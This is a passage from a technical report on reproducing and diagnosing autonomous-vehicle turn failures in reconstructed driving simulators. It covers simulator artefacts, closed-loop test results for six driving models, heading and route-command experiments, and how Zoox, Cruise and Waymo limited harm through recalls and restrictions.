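Two other simulators, AlpaSim and Odyssey, work on the same principle. NVIDIA's open-source AlpaSim runs its renderer, driving policy and physics as separate services that exchange messages, so an engineer can replace one without changing the others (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026). OmniDreams is a generative video model that replaces the usual renderer. The AlpaSim test set used in *LaWanle* has 433 clips of 20 seconds each. Odyssey has 100 longer city routes of up to 100 seconds. Its scenes come from *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), about 1,500 hours of driving logs collected in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. HUGSIM updates the scene four times a second, while AlpaSim and Odyssey update it ten times a second.

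### Where the reconstruction misleads

In AlpaSim, and in the version of Odyssey used for *LaWanle*, the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, describes a policy that stops correctly but sets off later than the human driver did. The recorded car behind sets off on schedule and hits it, whereas a real driver would have waited. Replayed traffic therefore penalises hesitation, which distorts any attempt to reproduce a car that stalls or moves off at the wrong moment. Replay also distorts left turns across traffic, because the oncoming car never brakes for the turning car and the simulator produces a crash where the street would have produced a near miss.

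HUGSIM also offers vehicles that respond, but none behaves much like a driver deciding whether to let someone turn. Some keep their distance from whatever is ahead, which requires a detailed map that only one of HUGSIM's four source datasets provides. In the other three, ordinary inserted traffic moves at constant speed. The aggressive vehicles predict the car's path and choose a trajectory that will meet it.

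Traffic lights are a bigger gap. *LaWanle* reports that HUGSIM has no signal state and that AlpaSim maps traffic lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes. HUGSIM also gives static objects a fixed appearance, so a light that changed during the recording is probably rendered incorrectly. Neither simulator is much use for reproducing the red-light failures in NHTSA's file. Odyssey is better suited to them. Six models, each tested once, ran between 32% and 59% of the red lights they met there.

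Rendering faults are harder to notice, because a scene can look excellent along the recorded path and poor beside it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the rule that keeps the road flat, the rendered road matched the recorded images slightly better, but from positions off the path it looked less like real images and showed artefacts. A manoeuvre failure usually takes the car off the path, so rendering may be worst just when the failure begins. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that HUGSIM renders views poorly when they are far from the recorded ones or very close to objects, and that pedestrians may blur.

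A rendered view can be checked against a real photograph taken from the same spot, but a single drive provides photographs only along its own path. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2025) therefore uses datasets in which cars drove through the same place several times. It builds the scene from one pass and tests it against photographs from another, slightly to the side. A manufacturer whose customers cross the same junction every day should have plenty of such passes.

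Gao and colleagues tested whether rendering changed one model's driving decisions. They gave the model real and rendered images from the recorded positions in 14 turns and counted the plans that went clearly wrong inside the junction. There were 4 wrong plans out of 182 with one kind of image and 5 out of 182 with the other. Poor rendering therefore doesn't explain the model's failures, at least along the recorded path. The test could not cover positions off that path, because no real images exist there.

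The simulator's controller can also cause failures that look like the policy's fault. In *Lao Siji*, the policy's plan sometimes required harder braking than the simulated brakes could deliver. AlpaSim's controller tracks the planned positions with no penalty for steering, so it steered instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. When a layer adjusted the plan's speed before the controller received it, the car never spun. An engineer who saw only the spins might have spent weeks retraining the policy when the fault was in the tracking software.

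A smaller mismatch can change which way a turn fails. Odyssey's controller follows the first second of each plan, while AlpaSim's looks one to two seconds ahead and so carries out more of each correction. In the controller swap mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues put a controller like AlpaSim's into Odyssey. The car then cut the corner on 6 of the 12 turns that had been clean, but 4 of 14 turns that had failed by running wide became clean. They tested only one policy from one training run, so the numbers are rough. Still, if a car runs wide on the road and cuts corners in the simulator, the controller is the first thing to check.

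### Why an open-loop test can miss a bad turn

Despite these flaws, reconstructed scenes are useful for studying turns, because the failure can be almost invisible in recordings alone. In the clearest example, four research models succeeded on at least 86% of NAVSIM's turn samples but failed far more turns once they had to drive.

NAVSIM gives a model one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. Gao and colleagues selected the 2,406 samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees during those four seconds. A plan counted as a success if it turned in the same direction as the driver, at least half as far, and passed NAVSIM's checks on collisions, road edges, driving direction and traffic lights.

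In about half the samples, the car is already turning when the test begins, and the models continue the turn 99–100% of the time. The route command gives the right direction in 97% of cases, because it comes from what the driver went on to do. Even in the samples that begin before the turn, the shape of the road and the car's recent motion are enough to make 92–97% of plans turn. By then the human driver has usually already slowed down and lined the car up for the turn.

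NAVSIM's own driving score penalizes missed turns even less. In one sample, the human driver turned 50 degrees to the right. A model called garage planned a 63-degree right turn and scored 0.98. A version of garage without route information planned to go almost straight, 4 degrees to the left, and scored 0.95. The score covers only four seconds of driving, which is too short for a car that misses its turn to leave the road, so the missed turn barely lowered the score. Over the whole test, removing the route information lowered garage's score by less than half a point out of 100. In the closed-loop simulators, it lowered the share of successful turns by 7 to 29 percentage points.

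The most direct comparison tests the same model, garage, in the same simulator, AlpaSim. When garage planned from the human driver's positions in turns, its plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames inside the junction. When garage drove the car and planned from its own positions, this rose to 12%. Replaying a human drive would have missed most of those bad plans.

A log of the failure is better evidence than a log of a good driver because it contains the positions the car reached under the faulty software. But at Level 2 the driver often takes over, and from then on the log shows the driver's path.

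There is still a good case for recorded tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the second version of NAVSIM, in which the model plans again from images rendered in advance at other positions. Across 83 planners, its results correlated strongly with closed-loop results, and the test needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulator. Gao and colleagues object that the additional views lie close to where the human driver was, so the model never receives a view that results from its own plan. The two findings are compatible, because a test can rank 83 very different planners in roughly the right order and still miss a weakness that the best of them share.

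### 269 turns on three simulators

For *LaWanle*, Gao and colleagues collected every suitable turn of about 90 degrees from the three simulators: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. They scored each turn separately, from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres past the exit. A model failed a turn only for one of the five reasons given earlier, which range from causing a collision to never reaching the junction. The table gives the share of turns each of six published models passed.

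| Model | Developed on | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | None of the three | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | None of the three | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | HUGSIM | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | HUGSIM | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | AlpaSim | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | AlpaSim | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The average over the six models and three simulators is 36%. The human figures come from replaying the recorded drive, so they are an imperfect baseline. On AlpaSim, the scene was built from that same drive, so a perfect result is expected. On HUGSIM, all the human failures are collisions with inserted vehicles, which the replayed car can't react to. On Odyssey, a corner of the car passes the edge of the mapped area by less than 80 centimetres. Even so, impossible turns can't explain the gap between the models and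 the recorded drive.

The second column, "Developed on", shows the simulator where a model's developers trained it or reported results. Five models were developed on one of the three simulators, including a policy that Gao and colleagues trained themselves on AlpaSim. These five pass 64% of turns on the simulator they were developed on and 36% on the other two. On AlpaSim, the three models developed there pass 54–76% of turns, and no other model passes more than 19%.

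Part of this may come from the turns, which differ between simulators, and garage's advantage is too small to be statistically clear. But the pattern should worry any company that tests mainly in its own simulator. That is its policy's home simulator, so a failure that customers report may be rarer there than on the road. A failure in an unfamiliar simulator is just as hard to interpret, because the unfamiliar images or controller may have caused it.

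An engineer who ran each turn only once could also easily have missed a failure and closed the case as "cannot reproduce". On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues drove every turn from eight starts. The standard start was 25 metres before the junction, and another was 40 metres before it. The other six shifted the car half a metre to either side, rotated it three degrees either way, or raised or lowered its speed by one metre per second. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%.

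Starting a simulation just before the junction saves time, but it can change the result. On HUGSIM, a late start gave the same outcome as the full drive in 316 of 363 cases. Gao and colleagues gave each model two seconds of driving history before it took control, because the outcomes agreed less often without it. On Odyssey, slightly different late starts agreed with each other in all 120 comparisons, but a late start matched the full drive in only 9 of 12 cases. Gao and colleagues therefore used full drives on Odyssey and AlpaSim.

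HUGSIM's rates are less certain than one would expect from 792 starts, because the 99 turns lie at only 22 places. Only 4 of the 21 possible comparisons between two models (HUGSIM's own model included) show a clear difference. More starts at one junction help in studying that junction but provide little information about others.

### When to accept a reproduction

These results suggest a procedure for reproducing a field failure in a reconstructed scene.

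1. **Restore the original system.** Load the software, map and route from the event, with the car's own controller. Check that the software makes the logged plans from the recorded images, and then that it makes similar plans from rendered images at the same positions.
2. **Start early enough.** Give the policy the images it would have had on the approach. Drive some runs from much further back, and move the start if the outcomes change.
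3. **Vary the start.** Take the range of positions, headings and speeds from cars that really approached the junction, and weight each start by how often it occurs. Extreme starts will produce failures more quickly, but their raw rate can't stand in for the rate on the road.
4. **Repeat identical runs.** In HUGSIM, a time limit of 0.05 seconds on the controller's calculation meant that a busy computer could change the result of a drive. Gao and colleagues removed the limit, after which a repeated run gave the same outcome. Until that is so, a difference between two starts may be noise.
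5. **Change the traffic.** Run the scene with replayed vehicles and again with vehicles that react. If the failure disappears, it may have depended on another car that behaved unnaturally.
6. **Run a comparison.** Drive a similar junction without the suspected condition, such as one with a clear arrow where the first had a worn one. The failure should be rarer there, as it was in the field.
7. **Compare rate and form.** The simulated failures should be about as frequent as the real ones, and the car should go wrong in the same place and in the same way. If drivers took over in the field, compare the paths only up to that moment.

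Suppose cars drove straight on from a left-turn lane in 6 of 300 passes through one junction. That is 2%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. An engineer runs the same software 400 times in a reconstruction of the junction, with starting conditions that match the fleet's, and it fails 12 times, or 3%, which is within that range. If the car drives straight on in most of those 12 runs, the engineer can accept the failure as reproduced and start looking for the cause.

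If the car never fails in 400 simulated runs, the scene probably lacks a condition that matters, because at a true failure rate of 2% the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 3,000. If the car drives straight on in 120 runs, the simulator is making the failure far too likely, perhaps through a coarse route or an outdated map, and a fix developed there may only correct the simulator's fault. If the car fails 12 times but clips the inside kerb in 11 of them, the engineer has found a different failure and the matching rate is a coincidence.

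## Diagnosing why the policy fails at the junction

Once engineers can reproduce a failure in simulation, they can change one thing at a time and see whether it still happens. If the policy learned by imitation, compounding error is the obvious cause to suspect, because it explains how a model can plan a turn correctly from a human driver's position and still fail when it drives the turn itself.

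### The worst case for an imitated policy

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get when one error leads to the next. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each of which can cost at most 1. In the situations an expert driver visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with an average probability of ε. The policy's expected total cost J(π) then has an upper limit:

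J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π*) is the expert's cost. The policy has T chances to make its first error, so the probability that it makes one is at most Tε. The proof assumes that the policy then incurs the full cost at every remaining step, and there can be up to T of these because the error can come early. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

A five-second turn with ten decisions a second has 50 steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows up to the equivalent of 2.5 additional completely failed steps per turn. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 0.05. Doubling the length of the drive doubles that smaller figure but quadruples the bound.

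The bound depends on a few assumptions. The error rate has to be measured in new situations on the expert's path, since a policy may have memorised its training examples. Each action also has to count as either right or wrong, but a steering angle is always a little off, so someone has to decide how much error counts as wrong. Most importantly, the bound allows for a policy that never recovers. If the policy always returned to the expert's path within k steps, the added cost would be roughly kTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Most of the models in *LaWanle* come closer to this on straight roads, where they steer a drifting car back. The bound shows that an imitated policy can fail after a small error, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does so at a junction.

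### Drives that part inside the junction

Gao and colleagues took the HUGSIM turns that a model passed from some of the eight starts and failed from others, and compared the passing and failing drives to check whether the cause lay in the approach. For most models, the failing drives were no worse on the approach. By 10 metres before the junction, the models had largely corrected their initial errors in heading and speed. Some of the initial sideways offset remained at the entry, from a fifth for the group's own policy to two thirds for AutoVLA. Ten metres out, the drives from four in five starts were heading within 2 degrees of the drives that passed, and two in five of these still failed.

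The group also paired each failing drive with a passing drive of the same turn and checked which one's heading differed more from the human driver's. Before the junction, the failing drive's heading differed more in 42–63% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Five metres past the entry, it differed more in 82%. Failing cars that left the road or hit something usually first did so inside the junction or just beyond it, at a median of 6.5 to 13 metres past the entry, depending on the model.

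The pattern has exceptions. When AutoVLA drove the same turn twice, the two paths were already at least a metre apart before the entry in 44% of the pairs in which one drive failed and 36% of the pairs in which both passed. For UniAD and the group's own policy, the sideways offset at the entry predicted some of the failures. But the passing cars also entered the junction a median of 0.27–0.65 metres and 2–6 degrees off the human path, so a car can enter off that path and still make the turn if it corrects the error in time.

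### Rotating the car by four degrees

These comparisons show only that heading errors and failures are correlated. To test whether a heading error causes failures, Gao and colleagues chose turns that a model normally passes and either rotated the car on the spot or moved it sideways at the junction entry. The table gives the number of these turns that the model then failed.

| Change at the entry | garage (AlpaSim) | The group's own policy (AlpaSim) | WA-JEPA (HUGSIM) |
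|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

On its weak side, each model failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns with a 4-degree rotation. With the 5-centimetre shift, one run in 176 failed.

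Geometry explains much of the difference. A car that points 4 degrees off its line and never corrects is 20 × sin 4°, or about 1.4 metres, to one side after 20 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. In a curve, the error rotates the whole arc, and on a ninety-degree turn with a radius of 12 metres the car ends up about 1.2 metres from where it should be. A 5-centimetre sideways shift stays 5 centimetres. The shift is a good check that interfering with the simulation does no harm by itself, but it's too small for a fair comparison of heading and position errors, because a shift of half a metre might well cause failures on some turns too.

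The models also survived most of the 4-degree rotations, which means they usually do correct such an error, at least partly.

A brief lapse in planning can cause an error of this size. In another experiment, the group replaced the model's plan inside the junction with a wrong one for half a second, then gave control back. This left the car rotated by 3–6 degrees but displaced by no more than 10 centimetres. When the wrong plan veered towards the inside of the turn, garage failed 6 of 16 turns and the group's own policy failed 11 of 27. None of the two models' first plans after regaining control steered the car back towards its line.

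If the plans lack a heading correction, adding one should rescue turns that fail. Gao and colleagues measured the angle between the car's heading and the human driver's at the same point, then rotated each plan by that angle before the controller received it. The median correction per plan was only 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. The corrections rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage, 9 of 19 for the group's own policy, and 20 of 42 across the three models tested on Odyssey. Applying the same angles with a random sign rescued 0, 2 and 1, respectively. Correcting the car's sideways position as well rescued no additional turns.

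This is strong evidence because the random-sign control rules out the possibility that any small nudge would have helped. But the evidence covers only about half of the failures tested, and in all 42 Odyssey turns the car had run wide, which is the kind of failure a heading correction is most likely to fix. The correction is also not a remedy, because it requires the path of a human driver who has already made the turn.

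### What the heading experiments leave open

Gao and colleagues ran interventions at the entry on three models, and the harmful direction differed between them. Garage and their own policy failed when the car pointed too far into the turn, whereas WA-JEPA failed when the car pointed too far out. WA-JEPA's plan rotates more than the car does, which could explain why an outward error gets worse. Before the runs, the group set a criterion for whether inward rotation had a causal effect. Their own policy met it and WA-JEPA did not.

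The direction also depends partly on the controller. The group took 12 Odyssey turns that its policy drove cleanly and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the turn. With Odyssey's controller, 5 turns stayed clean after an outward rotation and 7 after an inward one. With a controller like AlpaSim's, those counts were 9 and 4. An engineer therefore has to repeat the experiment with a real car's own controller before concluding that the car turns in too early or too late.

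Slow reactions do not seem to explain the failures. When *LaWanle* briefly delayed the models' new plans after the rotation, almost no additional turns failed, and some that had failed before now succeeded. The correction is too small, but the paper does not establish why.

The results also only partly fit the textbook account of compounding error, under which we would expect the car to drift well away from the human path before its plans go wrong. In failing turns, the car was typically 0.23–0.52 metres from that path at the first wrong plan inside the junction, closer than the 0.81–0.86 metres typical of clean turns. This doesn't rule out compounding error, because a car close to the path can still have an unfamiliar heading or speed. But it suggests that an engineer who searches the logs for cars far from the human path will start looking too late in the turn.

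### Tests that separate the other causes

Correcting the heading would help a car that runs wide at a junction, but not one that turns in front of oncoming traffic. To diagnose other causes, an engineer needs to change the reproduced scene in other ways.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that points to the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or late route instruction | Give the correct instruction, earlier | The car now takes the turn |
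| Ignored route instruction | Give every possible instruction at the same junction | The plan hardly changes |
| Learned shortcut | Change a detail that should not affect the decision | The plan changes |
| Misread signal or lane | Supply the correct reading, or make the marking clearer | The car now obeys it |
| Wrong prediction of another driver | Replace the prediction with what the driver really did | The car now waits, or goes |
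| Conflicting goals | Weaken one goal and leave the scene alone | The car changes its decision |

Each change needs to be compared with a dummy change of similar size, like the random-sign rotations. When Gao and colleagues gave garage navigation points that lay exactly on the human path, it passed 6 of 12 turns it had previously failed. It also passed 4 of the 12 when they delivered the original points 0.2 seconds later, so the first result doesn't show that inaccurate navigation caused half the failures. Many of these turns were so close to passing that almost any disturbance could make the difference.

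With the same method, they found little support for several other explanations. Planning more often rescued 3 of 12 turns for garage, fewer than the dummy change did, and none of 9 for WA-JEPA. Entering the turn too fast may still be a cause. Limiting the group's own policy to the human driver's entry speed rescued 5 of 17 turns, against 1 of 20 with the dummy change, although the car still strayed out of its lane in four of the five. Tests with samples this small can show that a cause doesn't explain most failures, but they can't rule out that it explains a few.

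### Route instructions that arrive but don't count

Giving the turn command earlier is an easy way to test whether it comes too late. Gao and colleagues gave it 40 metres before the junction, which fixed 2 of 20 failed turns for DrivoR and none of 19 for UniAD. Lateness was therefore not the main problem for either model.

A command can also have no effect even when it arrives in time. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* traces this to the recordings, which pair each junction with a single command, the one the driver followed. A model can then learn to copy the driver from the scene alone, because the command adds almost nothing. The study therefore tests models on the same junction with every command the road layout allows, and counts a command as followed if the last point of the four-second plan lies on the commanded route. Besides Hydra-MDP, whose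 result appears earlier, two other planners followed only 63% and 68% of the commands. Some of these failures may have been reasonable, because the cars were at most about two seconds from the junction and might already have been lined up for a different exit.

In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the navigation command from a planner called Transfuser, or replaced it with a random or fixed one. Transfuser's NAVSIM score was 84.0 with the correct commands and between 84.2 and 84.7 with the altered ones. They conclude that such models do not really use navigation information. The similar scores don't strongly support this conclusion, because NAVSIM hardly penalises a missed turn, as garage's results showed. In closed loop, garage without its route went straight on or the wrong way at 39%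 of its HUGSIM starts. Transfuser also responds to the command at least sometimes. When Hua and colleagues gave it the command "turn right" at a roundabout where the human driver had gone left, it planned a path against the traffic.

They also found that some commands in the training data are wrong. The labelling method derives the command from where the car went over the next few seconds or metres. A car that goes straight on at a roundabout first moves far to one side, so the method can label this "turn left". A car that changes lanes to prepare for a distant turn gets the label "go forward". A model trained on such examples may learn to rely less on the command, and a failure at a roundabout may come from wrong labels even if the route in the car's log is perfect.

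Testing a model at the same junction with different commands can show that it ignores its route, but not why. In *LaWanle*, WA-JEPA and DrivoR both often drove straight on where the route turned, but they had different faults.

For WA-JEPA, swapping "left" for "right" at a T-junction moved the end of the plan by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for UniAD and AutoVLA. The command reached the part of the network that makes the plan but had almost no influence there. Training did little to teach WA-JEPA to use the command, because the car's past motion already indicated the direction in 78% of the turns in its training data. When Gao and colleagues set the command to "straight" in 300 recorded turns, the model still followed the human driver's turn in 279. On the road, this kind of model would do well where there is only one way to go. On Odyssey, WA-JEPA reached the correct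 exit at 86% of the junctions with one possible exit and at 65% of those with several.

DrivoR responds to the command mainly at low speed. Below 3 metres per second, the command moved its plan by 15 degrees or more on a quarter of the steps. At the junctions it missed, DrivoR was typically travelling at 8.6 metres per second, and the command had that much effect on only 1% of the steps there. The model probably learned to turn only when slow because human drivers have usually slowed down by the time they turn. Gao and colleagues fed DrivoR a false speed of 2 metres per second on 110 missed turns, and it turned on 63 of them and passed 33. When they actually slowed the car to 2.5 metres per second, it turned on the same 63 but passed only 13, because it stalled in the junction or swung into the kerb. Slowing the car would therefore have replaced many of the missed turns with stalls and kerb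 strikes.

### Shortcuts in the training data

DrivoR uses speed as a learned shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but isn't the reason for it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in a planner that receives a list of nearby objects and their positions from the CARLA simulator, along with a simple road map. Because the planner doesn't use camera images, they could move a single cone or vehicle and see how the plan changed.

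In one scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane, and the planner steered around it. When the site was moved to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the obstacle were in front of it. When the warning sign was left in the car's lane and the cones behind it were removed, the planner drove at the sign. It had learned to react to cones rather than to whatever was blocking its lane.

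In another experiment, more relevant to junctions, the researchers rotated PlanT 2.0's car in place before an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the way around it. At a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, even though the oncoming cars were still there. PlanT 2.0 had learned from a rule-based driving program that pulled out only when the road was free. In its training data, a car at an angle nearly always had a clear road ahead, so the model had learned to associate the angle with driving on.

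A policy could learn the same thing from left turns across traffic, since a human driver who is angled across the junction has usually found a gap. This is only a guess about road cars, but an engineer can check it while running the rotation test from *LaWanle*. If the rotation mainly changes the path, the policy is correcting its heading badly. If the planned speed rises while an oncoming car is still approaching, the policy may be using the car's own angle as a cue to go.

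The shortcuts in PlanT 2.0 may be worse than those in a commercial system, because CARLA has few kinds of obstacle and the driving program handles each in nearly the same way every time. Human drivers vary more, which weakens such patterns but doesn't remove them. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their findings may not apply outside CARLA.

### Misread signals and lanes

If a car runs a red light, the engineer has to find out whether the software classified the light as green or classified it correctly and drove through anyway. In a modular system, the engineer can change the perceived state from green to red in the planner's input and rerun the planner. If the car now stops, the error was in perception.

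An end-to-end model may have no such interface. The signal it shows on the display can be a side output that does not affect the plan. UniAD, for example, produces a map of the drivable area, but the last step of its planning does not use that map. This step moves points of the plan away from predicted obstacles. According to Gao and colleagues, when it moved a point by more than a metre, it pushed the plan off the drivable area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back in 0.6%. An engineer who checked only whether UniAD had recognised the road edge would have found nothing wrong.

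For such a model, it's better to edit the image, for example by making the red light larger or brighter, or by hiding the green arrow for the next lane. If the car stops at the clearer light, it probably had trouble reading the original. If it stops only when the arrow is hidden, it was probably obeying the wrong signal. If it drives through every version, it more likely learned the wrong response to red lights. For a car that stops and then pulls away on red, the engineer should edit the images from just before it moves, including any cars alongside that set off first.

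Some models write out their reasoning, but this text may not reveal why they failed. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence before every plan. Within 25 metres of a turn on the route, only 9.5–17% of these sentences mentioned a turn. The plans kept the car's current speed whether the sentence was about stopping, yielding, following another car or going. The sentences describe the scene more than they control the driving, so "I should stop for the red light" in the log would not prove that the model's plan included a stop.

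Wrong-lane failures often start well before the stop line. On Odyssey, DrivoR cleanly made 2 of the 32 lane changes it needed before a junction, garage made 7 of 19, and the group's own policy made 10 of 40. If the car is already in the wrong lane 50 metres out, the engineer should start the test there.

### Left turns across traffic

Turning is more than a steering problem, even though collisions with other vehicles in which the model was at fault make up only about a tenth of the failed turns in *LaWanle*. *Lao Siji*, the companion paper about the group's own policy, shows this in its results by manoeuvre. Gao and colleagues scored each drive on the 433 AlpaSim scenes from 0 to 1. City lane-keeping and motorway driving reached 0.96, but left turns averaged 0.72, the lowest of eight types of scene.

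Over three training runs, the policy was at fault in 10 frontal collisions during left turns, 9 of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In right turns, it was at fault in 12 frontal collisions, 7 of them with a standing vehicle. At stops and when setting off from a stop line, it was also at fault in 12, 8 of them with crossing traffic.

Training the policy on its own driving greatly improved its steering. Across all the turns, drives that left the route fell from 21 to 3, and drives that ran off the road fell from 14 to 6. But frontal collisions in the whole test stayed at 15 per training run, and the policy did not clearly improve in scenes with crossing traffic. A car that runs off the road halfway through a left turn never meets the oncoming vehicle, so poor steering can hide a failure to handle traffic. Fixing the steering may therefore lead to collisions at the same junction.

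Some of these crashes may be artefacts, since replayed traffic never brakes for the policy. Still, the timing suggests a real problem. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human driver's timing, the policy went when the human had waited, putting it ahead by a median of two seconds.

A policy may fail to yield to another car for at least two reasons: it misjudged when the car would arrive, or it put too much weight on making progress. To tell which, an engineer can give the planner the other car's true future path. If the planner now waits, the prediction was wrong. If it still goes, the engineer should look at what the training rewarded. In an end-to-end model that takes no predictions as input, the nearest equivalent is to vary the oncoming car's speed and distance. A policy that misjudges speed will accept shorter gaps when the other car is fast, while one that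 puts too much weight on progress will accept short gaps at every speed.

*Lao Siji* gives reason to suspect a conflict between making progress and yielding. The corrections used in training could speed the car up but never slow it down, and a rule outside the network kept the car's target speed from falling too low. Gao and colleagues say both may have contributed, but they didn't remove either one separately. They also selected their policy using a test that deducts points when the car covers less than 80% of the human driver's distance.

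The scoring rule in NAVSIM contains a similar conflict:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. A car that keeps waiting to turn left gets full marks for everything but progress and scores 7/12. If it instead turns through a gap that is too short and narrowly avoids a crash, it loses the marks for time to collision but gains those for progress, and again scores 7/12. NAVSIM measures progress in relative terms, so real scores will rarely tie exactly, but training or selecting a model on such a score does little to favor waiting over taking the short gap.

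Some planners, such as Hydra-MDP, rate thousands of candidate plans and pick the best, which makes a conflict between terms in the rating easier to find. The engineer can compare the ratings of the plans for waiting and for going at the moment before the car moved off, and see which term decided the choice.

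## Limiting the harm with restrictions, map changes and rules

Retraining and testing a policy can take weeks, and the car may reach the same junction again the next day. Companies therefore try to limit the harm first, often before they know the cause. Their options, from fastest to slowest, are to suspend the service, keep the cars away from the manoeuvre, change the map, add a rule, or add a runtime guard, which monitors the policy and overrides its plan when a condition is met. The fast measures need almost no diagnosis, but they also prevent a lot of driving that the policy would have handled well. The slower ones prevent less of it but have to detect the failure as it develops.

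### Suspending the service

On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles in every area it served. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was standing, creeping or about to set off could lose track of a person lying right beside it. This could happen wherever a car stops, so closing one street would not have helped.

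By 15 May Zoox had confirmed the cause, changed the software, and tested it in simulation and on vehicles. It completed its safety clearance on 20 May. The next day Zoox updated the cars and resumed service, 13 days after the pause began.

A robotaxi operator can suspend a turn because it owns the fleet. A company that sells Level 2 software would have to take the feature away from every customer, including those who never drive through the junction in question. A suspension also stops the fleet from collecting new evidence about the turn, so engineers have to rely on simulation and test drives to decide when to allow it again.

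### Forbidding the manoeuvre

A company can keep most of its service running by banning only the manoeuvre that fails. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, did this in 2022 after a crash during an unprotected left turn (one across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). On 3 June, a driverless Cruise car was turning left as another vehicle approached in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise's software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard in the junction. The other vehicle went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

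Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. After releasing new software on 6 July, it gradually brought the turns back. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which covers 80 vehicles, lists one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Because there was only one event, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high, or about one in 22,000 turns.

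Cruise called the filing voluntary and cited a police report that put most of the blame on the other driver. According to Euronews (2022), NHTSA responded that the law required the filing. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) adds that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice and that Cruise had agreed in deference to the agency. For an engineer, blame matters less than Cruise's statement that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash, even though the other driver broke the rules.

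When a turn is banned, the navigation system plans a route without it. Waymo's cars in Arizona sometimes avoided unprotected left turns, according to ABC 17 News' *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*. The usual detour is to drive straight through the junction, make three right turns around the block and cross the junction again. Suppose a car fails 0.3% of its left turns at a junction. If it fails 0.05% of its right turns, the three right turns together carry half the risk of the left turn, not counting the extra crossings. If it fails 0.12% of its right turns, the detour is more dangerous than the left turn.

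The ban also works only if the policy follows its route. A model like WA-JEPA, whose plans hardly respond to the navigation command, might turn left anyway if it ended up in the left-turn lane.

### Restricting places and conditions

Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show how a company can restrict driving more narrowly. Neither concerns a junction failure, but the same measures would work at junctions.

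On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and in places where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

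This kind of restriction lets most of the service continue while the fault remains in the software. But it works only if someone can predict where the condition will occur. For example, a weather-based restriction would not keep a car away from a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

The second recall shows how a restriction can end too early. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

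According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A list of planned closures can help a car that fails to recognise a construction zone, but it doesn't correct how the software weighs hazards. This time, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

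At a junction, a map change can close a lane, forbid a turn or correct the position of a stop line. It takes little time or effort, and Tesla may have made one at Joppa. The correction applies only where someone has entered it, so another junction with the same layout stays dangerous. It can also become wrong when workers repaint the road, and it has no effect if the policy relies on its cameras instead of the map.

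### Adding rules to the car's commands

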